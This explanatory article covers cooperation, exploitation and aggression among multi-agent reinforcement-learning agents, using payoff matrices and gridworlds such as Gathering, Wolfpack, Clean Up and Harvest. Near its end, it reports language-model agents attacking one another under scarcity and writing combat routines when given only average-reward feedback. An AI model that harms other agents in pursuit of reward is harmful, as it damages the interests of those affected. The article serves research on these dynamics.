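# When reinforcement learning agents help, exploit or obstruct each other

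## What helping costs and when a learning agent has a reason to help

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial, error and reward. The agent observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number, the reward, that scores the result. Over many such steps, a learning algorithm adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward. Multi-agent reinforcement learning places several agents in the same world, where each agent's actions affect how much reward the others can collect. Some agents learn to help each other, while others learn to exploit the help they receive or end up obstructing each other. Which of these happens depends largely on how much reward an agent gives up by helping, and on whether what raises one agent's reward also raises the others'.

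### Policies, returns and Markov games

An agent's policy is the rule, learned in training, by which it chooses an action from what it observes. Training pushes the policy towards a high return. The return is the sum of the agent's rewards over an episode (one run of the simulated world from start to finish), with later rewards counting for less. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less. If the rewards are r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, the return is

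r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

An agent with a higher discount factor γ gives more weight to later rewards. A reward ten steps away keeps about a third of its value at γ = 0.9 and about nine tenths at γ = 0.99.

In Q-learning, a common algorithm, the agent keeps an estimate, written Q, of the return it can expect from each action in each situation. After each step, it moves the estimate for the action it took slightly towards the sum of the reward it received and γ times the highest estimate in the new situation. It usually picks the action with the highest estimate, but with a small probability ε it picks at random, because it cannot learn the value of an action it never tries.

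The standard model for several agents is the Markov game. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*, define it by a set of states, a set of actions and a reward function for each agent, and a transition rule. The rule gives the probability of each next state based only on the current state and all the agents' current actions. Many experiments use gridworlds, simulated worlds of square cells in which agents move and act in discrete steps.

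The simplest agent to put into a Markov game is an independent learner, which maximises its own return and treats the other agents as part of the environment. Any single-agent algorithm will then run unchanged, but this view of the other agents is slightly wrong. Garrido-Merchán (2026) points out in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that the other agents behave like an ordinary environment only while their policies stay fixed, and in training all the agents' policies change at once. An independent learner has no model of how its help might alter what another agent later learns. At best, it learns from experience that reward tends to follow certain helpful actions.

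### Helping, exploiting and obstructing

An agent helps another when it acts in a way that raises the other's expected return, whatever the motive. It obstructs when it lowers the other's expected return, deliberately or as a side effect. It exploits when it gains from another's cooperation without cooperating in return. These definitions depend on effects, so a researcher can test for each behaviour by running the environment with and without it and comparing returns. The helper's loss is the return it gives up by helping, including what it could have earned in the time it spent. In a gridworld, for example, an agent that spends forty steps clearing a path for another might have used them to collect a lot of food.

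Two agents have shared goals when success for one is also success for the other, and conflicting goals when success for one means a loss for the other. Their goals are independent when one agent's success does not determine whether the other succeeds. Agents with independent goals can still obstruct each other, for instance by standing in the same doorway.

Agents can have goals that look alike without sharing them. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) give the case of two agents that both want the same prize when only one can win it. Their goals are symmetric but conflict. Agents share goals only if they rank the outcomes identically, as teammates do when the team wins or loses the prize together. Even within a team, goals are seldom fully shared. Du and colleagues imagine a football club that pays its players a bonus for each goal they personally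 score. Everyone still wants to win, but a player near the goal now has some reason to shoot when passing would be better for the team.

### Four payoffs and a dilemma

Game theorists study this mixture of common and private interest with a very small model. Two agents each choose, once and at the same moment, to cooperate or to defect. Four payoffs describe everything that can happen:

- R, the reward each agent gets when both cooperate
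- P, the punishment each gets when both defect
- T, the temptation payoff of an agent that defects against a cooperator
- S, the sucker's payoff of an agent that cooperates with a defector

In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) define a social dilemma as a game where mutual cooperation is better than mutual defection (R > P), being exploited (R > S), and taking turns at exploiting each other (2R > T + S). There must also be a reason to defect. This can be greed (T > R), where exploiting a cooperator yields more reward than cooperating with it, or fear (P > S), where an agent that expects its partner to defect does better by defecting too. "Greed" and "fear" here refer only to differences between payoffs.

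Greed and fear can occur separately. In the game of Chicken, with R = 3, T = 4, S = 1 and P = 0, greed is the only reason to defect, because an agent facing a defector still does better by cooperating. In the Stag Hunt, with R = 4, T = 3, S = 0 and P = 1, fear is the only reason to defect, because an agent sure that its partner would cooperate would always cooperate too. The Prisoner's Dilemma gives agents both reasons. The difference matters to anyone trying to get agents to cooperate, because assuring an agent that its partner will cooperate removes the fear but not the greed.

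Now put a price on helping. Suppose an agent can pay a cost c to give the other agent a benefit b. Researchers call this the donation game. If both help, each receives b and pays c, so R = b − c. An agent that takes help and gives none gets T = b. An agent that gives help and gets none has S = −c. If nobody helps, P = 0. With b fixed at 5, and a cost of 1, 2 or 3, the payoffs are:

| Cost c | R = b − c | T = b | S = −c | P |
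|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | −2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 | −3 | 0 |

All three rows satisfy the conditions for a dilemma. In each, greed (T − R) and fear (P − S) both equal c, the cost of helping. That cost is therefore the only reason not to help, and it is the same whatever the other agent does.

Raising the cost of help also increases the conflict between the agents' interests. Each act of help adds b − c to the pair's joint payoff, so it adds 4 when c = 1 but only 2 when c = 3. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) considers what happens as c approaches b. The game approaches a zero-sum one, in which help only moves payoff from one agent to the other, and at c = b no strategy, however long its memory, can make cooperation the best reply.

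### Why cooperation belongs to a policy

Agents in a gridworld choose actions such as stepping left or turning round, and the same step can be part of a generous plan or a hostile one. Leibo and colleagues therefore apply the words "cooperate" and "defect" to whole policies. Their sequential social dilemma consists of a Markov game and two separate sets of policies, one counted as cooperative and the other as defecting. Testing a game involves choosing a policy from each set and playing the possible pairings from a starting state: two cooperators, two defectors, and one of each. The agents' long-term expected returns give R, P, S and T. The game is a sequential social dilemma if these values meet the conditions above for at least one starting state.

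An agent can be more or less cooperative, so the researcher has to decide which policies count as cooperative. In Gathering, where two agents collect apples and can temporarily knock each other out of play, Leibo and colleagues set two cut-offs for how often a policy attacks. Policies below the lower cut-off count as cooperative, those above the higher one count as defecting, and those in between count as neither.

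Unlike the four-payoff table, this definition takes into account how agents learn and act. An agent in a Markov game has to learn how to cooperate while also learning whether cooperating benefits it, and one of the two policies, cooperating or defecting, may be much harder to learn than the other. The agent also acts on partial information and can react to what its partner has begun to do. Two gridworlds with the same kind of payoff table may therefore produce different behaviour after training. The donation game is a better guide to the incentives in these worlds than to the difficulty of learning in them.

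### Three thresholds, one ratio

In a single round of the donation game, a selfish agent counts only its own reward. If the other agent helps, the selfish agent gets b − c by helping and b by refusing. If the other agent refuses, the selfish agent gets −c by helping and 0 by refusing. Refusing is better by c in both cases, so a selfish agent that calculates its rewards correctly never helps, for any of the three values of c.

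Learning agents can misjudge the value of their actions. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, analysed pairs of Q-learners in this one-shot game. Mutual defection was the only equilibrium in which each agent's action was its best reply. But two learners that began with optimistic estimates and explored little could keep cooperating most of the time. While both cooperate, they seldom try defection, so they seldom update their low estimate of its value. When they do switch, they defect against each other, the estimate drops at once, and they switch back. In the analysis, this requires an exploration rate below 1 − √(c/b), which is about 0.55, 0.37 and 0.23 for the three costs. Geng and colleagues rightly regard this as an artefact of poor exploration, but the same artefact may be present when an experiment reports that selfish agents have learned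 to cooperate.

We can also change what the agent values by adding w times the other agent's reward to its own. Helping then subtracts c from the agent's total and adds wb, so the agent helps when w is greater than c/b. With b = 5, w must exceed 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6 when c is 1, 2 or 3, respectively. This threshold doesn't depend on the other agent's behaviour, so an agent above it helps even a partner that exploits it.

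*Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) gives a related measure. Suppose each of two agents keeps a share s of its own reward and gives the rest to the other. A helper then loses sc and gains (1 − s)b, so it benefits from helping as long as s is below b/(b + c). This limit is the game's self-interest level, and in the example it is 0.83, 0.71 or 0.63. When c is small relative to b, agents can keep more than four fifths of their own reward and still solve the dilemma.

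The third calculation leaves the agents selfish and lets them meet again, endlessly. Suppose both follow a policy of permanent punishment: help until somebody defects, then never help again. An agent that keeps to the policy gets b − c in every round, and the discounted sum is (b − c)/(1 − γ). An agent that defects gets b once and nothing afterwards. Cooperation holds if

(b − c)/(1 − γ) ≥ b, which simplifies to γ ≥ c/b.

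The thresholds are again 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. When c = 2 and γ = 0.5, cooperating is worth 3/0.5 = 6 and defecting is worth 5, so the agent does better to cooperate. At γ = 0.3, cooperating is worth only 3/0.7, or about 4.3, so the agent does better to defect. Garrido-Merchán derives the general condition, γ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P), for payoffs that do not come from a donation game.

The result requires that the agents not know which round is last. In a known last round, no agent has a reason to help, so defecting in the round before it loses no future help, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The agents also need some record of the past. A policy that ignores history can sustain only mutual defection in this game, but a single bit of memory is enough for permanent punishment. The environment can also hold the record. Geng and colleagues studied a version in which any defection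 degrades the environment, making help worth less until both agents cooperate again. Agents that saw only the state of the environment, not each other's past moves, could sustain cooperation if they were patient enough.

### Why sustainable help may never be learned

When γ ≥ c/b, two agents already following the policy of permanent punishment have no reason to leave it. Training may not bring them to that policy, however, because always defecting is also stable, at every discount factor. If the other agent never helps, an agent that helps it loses c and gains nothing.

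There are many other equilibria. Under the folk theorem, a classical result in game theory, agents that are patient enough can sustain nearly any pair of average payoffs in equilibrium, provided the game allows that pair and each agent gets more than it could be held down to. With b = 5 and c = 1, both agents could get 4 per round, or one could get nearly 4.8 while the other gets barely more than 0, which amounts to exploitation. Garrido-Merchán therefore holds that reporting that agents "reached an equilibrium" conveys almost nothing. One has to ask which equilibrium they reached, and that depends on the algorithm, the memory and the discount factor together.

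Geng and colleagues found that when two Q-learners remember only the previous round and rarely explore, only three policies are stable: always defecting, permanent punishment, and one called win-stay, lose-shift. This last policy cooperates if both agents did the same thing in the previous round and defects otherwise, so two agents following it punish a defection once and then return to cooperating. It is stable only if the discount factor γ is above c/(b − c), which is a stricter condition. The threshold is 0.25 when c = 1 and 0.67 when c = 2. When c = 3 it is 1.5, which no discount factor can reach, so the policy cannot be stable.

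Permanent punishment has a lower threshold but works poorly when agents sometimes move at random. By the formula of Geng and colleagues, with b = 5, c = 1 and agents exploring a tenth of the time, it is stable only for discount factors between about 0.23 and 0.89. There is an upper limit because the partner sometimes cooperates by accident during the punishment phase, and an agent that happens to help in the same round restarts cooperation. A very patient agent expects to gain more by helping in case this happens than by punishing, so it no longer carries out the punishment.

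Learning agents do sometimes come to cooperate. In simulations with b = 5, c = 1 and γ = 0.999, Geng and colleagues started their agents with estimates that favoured defection in every situation, and the agents moved to win-stay, lose-shift. Each update averaged a batch of only 64 interactions, and the resulting sampling noise helped the agents escape defection. In a separate experiment with a Stag Hunt, agents escaped faster with smaller batches and stayed stuck with large ones. Whether two agents learn to help each other can therefore depend on batch size, a technical setting unrelated to the cost of helping or the agents' goals. In *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning* (2021), however, plain Q-learners settled into poor equilibria even though they had a reputation system that could have supported cooperation.

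Patience can also make agents less cooperative. In both gridworlds that Leibo and colleagues built, agents with higher discount factors defected more readily. In Gathering, this is probably because attacking a rival brings no immediate reward and benefits the attacker only later, when it has the apples to itself. In the repeated donation game, the gains from defection come before those from cooperation, but a Markov game need not have that timing.

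Training can fail to teach an agent to help even when helping is in its own interest. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, found this in Externality Mushrooms, a gridworld with five agents. A red mushroom gives a reward of 1 to the agent that eats it. A green one gives 2, split equally among all five, so the eater gets 0.4 and gives up 0.6 by not choosing red. But eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, and the eater later shares in every green mushroom the others eat. Over a whole episode, green is the better choice even for an agent that cares only about itself. Agents that started with all five present ate almost nothing but red, and all of them earned less reward as a result.

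The difficulty was credit assignment, which means working out which earlier action, and whose, produced a later reward. The payoff from eating a green mushroom arrives many steps later, through what other agents eat. Willis and colleagues addressed this by training a single agent first and adding the others one at a time. A lone agent gets the full reward of 2 from a green mushroom, so it learns to eat them while the benefit is obvious.

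### Three ways for help to pay

Shared reward is the most direct way to give a learner a reason to help, and the designer can set it up before training. If both agents receive the sum of their rewards, then w = 1 and each helps whenever b is greater than c. However, sharing reward makes credit harder to assign. A single team score doesn't show which agent earned it, so an agent that does nothing useful gets the same reward as a partner that does the work. Du and colleagues call this the lazy agent problem.

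A task that needs both agents can make helping worthwhile without changing what they value. Suppose the example is changed so that each agent can give up c to contribute to a joint job, and each receives b only if both contribute. R is still b − c, but an agent that holds back gets nothing, so T = 0 and there is no greed. There is still fear, because an agent that contributes alone loses c. If an agent expects its partner to contribute with probability p, contributing yields pb − c on average, which is positive when p exceeds c/b. The earlier values of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 are now the levels of confidence in a partner that an agent must exceed. When c is 3, an agent has a reason to contribute only if it expects its partner to do so more than 60% of the time. Early in training, when agents act more or less at random, no partner is that reliable.

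An agent can also benefit from helping when the agent it helped treats it better later in return, as in repeated games. This requires more of the learner than the other reasons to help. The agents must meet again, and the helped agent must be able to tell who helped it and have a policy that treats helpers better than defectors. An independent learner observes that response only as a pattern in its own rewards, so some researchers have built learning methods that take the other agent's learning into account.

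Where agents rarely meet the same partner twice, reputation can let third parties respond to how an agent has treated others. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) studies this with nine language-model agents that can gossip about one another, using b = 5, c = 1 and a discount factor γ of 0.99, far above the 0.2 that its analysis requires. Geng and colleagues found that if an agent sees its partner's reputation only with probability q, and otherwise assumes it is good, the condition tightens to γq > c/b. If c = 3 and b is still 5, even an agent with γ close to 1 has no reason to help unless others can see its reputation more than 60% of the time.

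## Gathering and Wolfpack, where agents compete for food or hunt together

The donation game fixes how much an agent gives up by helping, but in a gridworld that amount depends on how long actions take, how far apart things are and what the other agent does in the meantime. Leibo and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind built two gridworlds to study cooperation under these conditions. In Gathering, two agents collect apples in the same place, and an agent cooperates by leaving the other alone. In Wolfpack, two agents chase the same prey, and they cooperate by being close together when one catches it. Both games can produce the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma, but giving the agents larger neural networks made them less cooperative in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack.

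### The rules of Gathering

In Gathering, an agent receives a reward of 1 for each apple it collects. The apple then disappears and grows back after a set number of steps. An agent can step forwards, backwards, left or right, turn left or right, stand still, or fire a beam straight ahead. Two hits from the beam "tag" a rival, which removes it from the game for a set time. Tagging doesn't directly change either agent's reward, so the only benefit to the attacker is having the apples to itself while its rival is away.

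Each agent sees a window reaching 15 squares ahead and 10 to either side, so it cannot see a rival behind it. Kahn's *Google DeepMind Researches Why Robots Kill or Cooperate* reports Leibo's comment that the agents also had no short-term memory and so could not infer each other's intent. An agent that returns after being tagged cannot remember the attack, and it cannot spare a rival because that rival spared it earlier. This rules out the kind of reciprocity that sustains help in the repeated donation game.

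Both agents were independent learners, each with its own deep Q-network, a neural network that takes in the picture the agent sees and estimates Q for each of the eight actions. The network replaces a table of estimates because an agent sees too many different pictures to keep an entry for each. The standard network was small, with two hidden layers of 32 units. Training ran for 40,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each. The agents acted entirely at random at first, and a tenth of the time by the end of training. With the standard discount factor of 0.99, an apple 100 steps away still counted for about 37% of its value, so an agent could in principle learn that firing now leads to more apples later.

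Leibo and colleagues measured aggression as the number of times an agent fired its beam divided by the time both agents were in play. The count includes misses, so it measures how often an agent tries to attack.

### Why scarce apples and long removals lead to attacks

The experimenters varied how quickly apples grew back and how long a tagged agent stayed out of the game. Agents learned to fire more often when apples were scarcer or tagged agents stayed out longer. These differences appeared early in training and mostly lasted. When an agent's firing rate did change with further training, it nearly always rose.

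A made-up example shows why both settings matter. Suppose the world yields one apple every ten steps, and an agent can collect at most one every four. Two agents that share equally get 0.05 apples per step each. If one of them spends five steps lining up and landing two hits, it gives up 0.25 apples, then gains an extra 0.05 for each step its rival is gone. If the rival is gone for five steps, the attacker only recovers the apples it gave up. If the rival is gone for 25 steps, the attacker gains 1.25 apples, five times what it gave up.

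If the world instead yields one apple every two steps, both agents can collect at full speed side by side. The attacker then gains nothing from being alone and loses the 1.25 apples it could have collected in the time it spent aiming. Likewise, in the experiment, even the most patient agents did not learn to attack when apples grew back faster than a single agent could collect them.

An agent that cooperates in Gathering therefore gives up the extra apples it could have had by attacking, and it gives up more when apples are scarcer and removals longer. A longer removal hurts the victim and gives the attacker a longer monopoly on the apples, so the paper's name for the removal time, "conflict-cost", can wrongly suggest that increasing it discourages attacks. Longer removals also strengthen the other motive for defecting, fear, because an agent that never fires has more to lose to a rival that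 does.

*Scalable Centralized Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Policy Gradients* (2018) describes a larger world, Survivor, in which an agent receives a small penalty for killing another. With 230 agents, most ate and survived. With 630 agents and far too little food, those near the food rushed to eat, while those further away attacked others despite the penalty. These agents learned by policy gradients, which adjust the policy directly, so the effect of scarcity is not limited to deep Q-networks.

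Two more environments fit the pattern. In *MAgent* (2017), agents in a gathering game with many players learned to rush for food first and to try to kill each other when they came close. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017), agents first learned to tag one another when apples were very scarce, then did so at increasing levels of abundance as training continued.

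### Hunting together in Wolfpack

In Wolfpack, two learning agents play wolves that hunt a third player, the prey. A wolf captures the prey by touching it. If the other wolf is within a set distance of the prey, called the capture radius, both wolves get a team reward. Otherwise, the capturing wolf gets a lone reward. The rule is based on the idea that a lone wolf risks losing the carcass to scavengers, while two wolves can defend it.

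The wolves' interests coincide at a joint capture because both are rewarded, but a wolf may first have to spend time finding its partner or waiting for it. Suppose a wolf has reached the prey and could catch it now, but its partner is 20 steps away. With a discount factor of 0.99, the team reward is worth about 82% of what it would be worth immediately. If the team reward is twice the lone reward, waiting is better only if the partner has more than about a 61% chance of arriving before the prey gets away. If it is five times the lone reward, a chance of about 25% is enough. This calculation ignores later hunts. As in the joint job of the previous section, cooperating makes sense only if an agent is confident enough in its partner.

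The wolves learned two ways of cooperating. In one, they first found each other and then hunted as a pair. In the other, a wolf that had found the prey waited nearby for its partner before capturing it. Leibo and colleagues measured cooperation by the lone-wolf rate, which is two minus the average number of wolves per capture. The rate is 1 if the wolves always capture prey alone and 0 if they always capture it together, so both strategies lower it and count as cooperation.

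A larger team bonus and a wider capture radius both led to more joint captures. The bonus result is better evidence that the wolves changed their behavior, because a wider radius makes it more likely that a partner happens to be inside it. Some of that increase would occur even if the wolves behaved as before.

### Estimating a payoff matrix from trained policies

Neither game comes with values for R, T, S and P, the four payoffs that define a dilemma. Leibo and colleagues estimated them by playing trained policies against each other:

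1. They trained pairs of agents under many different conditions.
2. They sorted the policies by those conditions. In Gathering, policies from worlds with plentiful apples and short removals counted as cooperative, and policies from worlds with scarce apples and long removals counted as defecting. In Wolfpack, a wide radius and a large team bonus produced the cooperative set, and a narrow radius and a small bonus produced the defecting set.
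3. For each player, they drew one cooperative and one defecting policy.
4. They played the four possible pairings against each other for an episode in a world with chosen settings, and entered the rewards in the matching cells of a two-by-two table.
5. They repeated the draw until the averages in the cells settled, and then did the same for other settings.

The differences T − R and P − S then measure the greed and fear in each world. In Gathering, some settings produced no dilemma, and most of the others produced a Prisoner's Dilemma. Greed comes from the chance to remove a rival and take all the apples. Fear arises because an agent that never fires gets no time alone with the apples when its rival is aggressive, whereas two aggressive agents tend to take turns tagging each other, so each gets some. Wolfpack produced all three classic dilemmas, Chicken, Stag Hunt and Prisoner's Dilemma,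 depending on the settings.

A later experiment shows what such a table looks like with numbers in it. Yasir, Howes and colleagues (2024), in *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma*, put a Stag Hunt on a five-by-five grid. Two agents earn 25 each by standing on the stag's square together. An agent that meets the stag alone loses 1, and one that steps on a plant earns 2. The researchers obtained one set of policies that hunted and another that foraged, and averaged the rewards of each pairing over 5,000 episodes. In a version where the stag wanders at random and everyone starts from a fixed place, the payoffs, averaged over the two players, were:

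| | Partner hunts | Partner forages |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent hunts** | R = 15.28 | S = 0.37 |
| **Agent forages** | T = 1.95 | P = 1.99 |

When its partner hunts, an agent gets 13.33 less by foraging than by hunting, so greed gives it no reason to forage. But when its partner forages, an agent gets 1.62 less by hunting than by foraging, and the fear of hunting alone is what defines a Stag Hunt.

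*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) applied a similar test to a two-agent version of Harvest, a game in which picking every apple prevents regrowth. It found that the game was a Prisoner's Dilemma, with a payoff of about 0.3 for each agent under mutual cooperation and 0.06 under mutual defection.

### What a payoff matrix can and cannot establish

A matrix of this kind gives an agent's incentive to choose each of two kinds of policy if it had to commit to one for a whole episode. It does not establish that either choice is an equilibrium of the full Markov game, because agents in that game can adopt policies outside both sets. For example, a policy that fires only at a rival facing it might do better than constant peace or constant attack. Leibo and colleagues also took their policies from opposite ends of the range of conditions, and policies from the middle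 might have given different payoffs.

The estimates can also depend on whether partners have trained together. In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of independent learners several times, changing only the random seed, then swapped partners between runs. In Laser Tag, where an agent scores a point for each rival it tags, the swapped pairs received 34% to 72% less reward than the original pairs, depending on the map. In a version of Gathering without tagging, the drop was only 0.3%.

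This is more of a worry for Wolfpack than for peaceful apple-picking. Two wolves that learned to cooperate in separate runs may do so in different ways. If one looks for its partner while the other waits by the prey, they may do worse together than either did in training. The estimate of R would then be too low, and the game would look less favourable to cooperation than it is.

Using copies of one policy can also cause trouble. In *Exploring the Impact of Tunable Agents in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, O'Callaghan and Mannion (2021) paired a cooperative wolf with a copy of itself in their own simplified Wolfpack, and mutual cooperation came out surprisingly badly. Watching the episodes, they saw that the two wolves often stepped onto the same square, where each could see only one wolf. With no partner in view, neither had a reason to approach the prey, and because both ran the same network,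 they made the same moves until the episode ended. The problem disappeared when the researchers paired wolves from separate training runs.

The most serious limit is that a payoff matrix leaves out how hard each policy is to learn. By the Stag Hunt table above, hunting is the better choice for an agent even if its partner hunts just 11% of the time. Yet when Yasir and colleagues trained independent learners from scratch in that world, the agents almost always foraged. The researchers call foraging "risk-dominant", meaning the safer choice when an agent is unsure what its partner will do. But the usual test of risk dominance assumes a partner equally likely to hunt or forage, and by that test hunting is safer, with an expected payoff of about 7.8 compared with 2 for foraging.

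The researchers also trained a single controller to move both agents and maximise their combined reward, and it did about as badly in the same worlds. It had no partner to fear, so fear of an unreliable partner is a poor explanation for what the separate agents learned. The table's R of 15.28 applies to two agents that already know how to corner a wandering stag, which agents don't know how to do at the start of training.

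### Patience, experience and network size

Leibo and colleagues varied three properties of the agents as well as the worlds. The first was the discount factor. Patient agents defected more in both games. In Gathering, the late benefit of an attack can explain this, but in Wolfpack, wolves also have to wait for a partner to get a larger reward, so one would expect patience to make them more cooperative.

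The second was the size of the store of past experience from which each network learned, either the latest 100,000 steps or the latest million. The researchers call this the batch size, but it differs from what Geng and colleagues varied, which was the number of interactions averaged in one update. The larger store reduced defection in both games. The researchers suggest that in Gathering, extra experience of a rival helps an agent dodge the beam more than it helps it aim. In Wolfpack, the larger store gives the wolves more opportunity to learn to coordinate.

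The third was the number of hidden units in the network. Agents with larger networks defected more in Gathering but less in Wolfpack. DeepMind's own summary, *Understanding Agent Cooperation* (Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues, 2017), adds that in Gathering, agents with larger networks were more aggressive at every level of scarcity.

Leibo and colleagues explain these results by how hard each behaviour is to learn. In Gathering, an agent can collect apples while almost ignoring its rival. To tag the rival, it has to track a moving target, face it and hit it twice, and learn that doing so leads to more apples later. In Wolfpack, hunting alone is easier to learn because the wolf need only follow the prey, while a cooperative wolf must also consider where its partner is. Extra network units therefore help an agent learn to attack in Gathering and to cooperate in Wolfpack.

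This account is plausible, but the researchers did not test it separately. They compared only two network sizes and did not measure the difficulty of each behaviour on its own. Network size can also affect how consistent the results are. *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (2023), which studied a different game, used networks of 128 units because cooperation levels varied much more between runs with 64.

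The partner-swapping results of Lanctot and colleagues give the claim about Gathering some independent support. Changing partners barely reduced performance in apple-picking but lowered it by a third or more in a game of tagging. We would expect this if an agent's success depends heavily on the other agent in tagging but hardly at all in apple-picking. The comparison is imperfect because the tagging game rewarded tags directly and the agents used a different learning algorithm.

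Yasir and colleagues come closer to a direct test because they varied how hard it was to cooperate without changing the rewards. They made eight versions of their Stag Hunt by fixing or randomising where the agents started, where the stag started and how the stag moved. In five versions, pairs learned to hunt together much of the time. In the other three, all with a randomly moving stag, they foraged instead, earning a combined reward of about 4 out of a possible 50. Longer training and a search over the learning settings did not help.

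Training in stages did help. The researchers first removed the reward for plants and penalized the agents 0.5 for every step, so hunting was the only source of reward. After 500 rounds, they restored the original rewards and trained the agents for another 500. The agents continued to receive far more reward than foragers could. They had been capable of hunting together from the start, and the original rewards were enough to sustain it once they had learned how.

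### Are smarter agents more aggressive?

When DeepMind published the work in February 2017, some of the press simplified the result to a link between intelligence and aggression. OODA Loop's *Google's new AI has learned to become "highly aggressive" in stressful situations* (2017) quotes a ScienceAlert article as saying that aggression set in only when the team tested more complex agents, and that more intelligent agents were better able to learn aggressive tactics. Fortune (2017) also reported that smarter agents were more likely to collaborate in the hunting game.

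Agents with larger networks attacked more in Gathering but cooperated more in Wolfpack, so the results do not show that smarter agents are generally more aggressive. Even in Gathering, agents with the standard small network became highly aggressive when apples were scarce, so network size did not trigger the aggression. "Smarter" also overstates the difference, because the larger networks had only a few more hidden units and the agents had no memory. Agents with larger networks were more likely to learn whichever rewarding behaviour was harder, which in Gathering was attacking.

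At the other extreme, Loukides (2017), an executive at the technology publisher O'Reilly Media, argued that we learn "nothing at all" from the experiment. Nobody should be surprised when an agent fires a beam that gets it more apples, but the reversal between the two games is more informative because the payoffs alone would not have predicted it.

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) gives only limited support to the press version. It placed language models in a simulated world where they could gather energy, share it, reproduce and attack one another. When resources were abundant, agents shared them. Only the larger models became aggressive, and under extreme scarcity their attack rates exceeded 80%. Scarcity and larger size also increased aggression in Gathering. But these models were already trained on text and did not learn to attack by trial and error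 in the game, so the difficulty of learning to aim cannot explain the difference between large and small ones. The experiment was also a contest over food, so it gives no reason to expect larger models to be more aggressive in a game like Wolfpack, where agents are rewarded for joining forces.

### Later versions of the two games

O'Callaghan and Mannion's 2021 version of Wolfpack is the later version closest to the original, though they simplified it considerably. Their wolves saw the whole grid, which was 16 squares wide instead of 20, and did not have to turn to look around. The prey moved at random, which may differ from the original game, because the researchers found it unclear how the original prey behaved. They also split the reward into separate signals for lone and team captures so they could adjust how much each wolf valued each kind.

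Their payoff matrix showed neither greed nor fear. Cooperating was the best choice against either type of partner, so the game was not a social dilemma. This does not overturn the 2017 result, which also included settings without a dilemma. The two matrices also measure different things. O'Callaghan and Mannion scored cooperative wolves by their rate of team captures and defecting wolves by their rate of lone captures, so comparing the rows shows which type was better at its own task, not which choice would earn more of a common reward.

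Neither this experiment nor the gridworld Stag Hunt varied the size of the network, so neither tests the best-known finding of 2017. Retesting it need not take much computation. HumanCompatibleAI's *multi-agent*, an open-source environment in the style of Gathering, includes an agent that users can retrain in a couple of minutes, though against an opponent that moves at random.

In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego (2026) rebuilt Gathering for ten agents and replaced the learning process with a language model, either Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. The model wrote a program that controlled all ten agents, then revised it three times, each time using feedback on how it had performed. Two hits from the beam still removed a rival, here for 25 steps. But Gallego instructed the model to maximise the average reward of the agents, which all ran the same code. This removes most of the incentive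 for greed, since whatever one copy gains by tagging another is at least partly offset in the average by what the other loses.

The best programs collected about 4.6 apples per step among the ten agents, while a simple hand-written program that walked to the nearest apple and never fired collected only 1.3. Avoiding conflict was evidently not enough with so many agents, because several may head for the same apple. Leibo and colleagues had already noted that the most efficient cooperation in Gathering might need coordination for this reason. In one solution, the language models divided the map into territories, giving each agent the squares it could reach before the others. Peaceful collecting is the easier behaviour in Gathering, but a more capable agent can also discover a harder and more productive form of cooperation.

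Whether the models' programs attacked depended partly on the feedback. When Gallego gave the models measures of equality, sustainability and peace alongside the average reward, they wrote programs that divided the territory and never attacked. With only the average reward, they wrote elaborate combat routines, even though every target was a copy of the attacker. With Gemini, the two kinds of feedback led to almost identical harvests, 4.59 and 4.58 apples per step, so the average reward alone was little basis for choosing between the two strategies.

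## Clean Up and Harvest, where one agent pays and the whole group gains

In Gathering and Wolfpack, an agent that gives something up benefits a single partner. In a larger group, one agent's sacrifice can benefit everyone, including agents that gave up nothing. The gridworlds Clean Up and Harvest have become standard tests of this situation. In Clean Up, apples grow only if an agent takes time away from picking them to clean a river. In Harvest, apples grow back only if the agents leave some unpicked. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind studied both games with groups of five in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018).

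### Where the cost of helping falls

In Clean Up, the orchard and the river are in different parts of the map. An agent gets a reward of 1 for each apple and nothing for cleaning. New waste appears in the river with a probability of 0.5 at each step until it covers 40% of the water. No apples grow at that level, but below it, they grow faster the cleaner the river is. Each episode starts with the river full of waste, so no agent can earn anything until somebody has cleaned. The cleaning beam has a short range, so a cleaner has to walk away from the orchard. It gives up the apples it could have picked in that time, and other agents may eat the new ones before it gets back.

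In Harvest, an agent cooperates by leaving apples unpicked where few remain, because apples regrow only near other apples. The chance per step that an empty spot grows an apple depends on how many apples lie within two squares of it: 0.05 with three or more, 0.02 with two, 0.005 with one, and zero with none. The average wait for a new apple is therefore 20, 50 or 200 steps when there are apples nearby, in an episode of 1,000 steps. The agent gives up little each time it leaves an apple, but its restraint achieves nothing if a rival takes the same apple a moment later.

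*Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026) describes Clean Up as a problem of "asymmetric provision", where cleaners give up reward and everyone benefits, and contrasts it with "symmetric restraint", where every agent faces the same temptation. Harvest is a problem of restraint. Nearly every agent has to hold back because one greedy agent can permanently strip a patch, whereas a group playing Clean Up can do well with a few cleaners.

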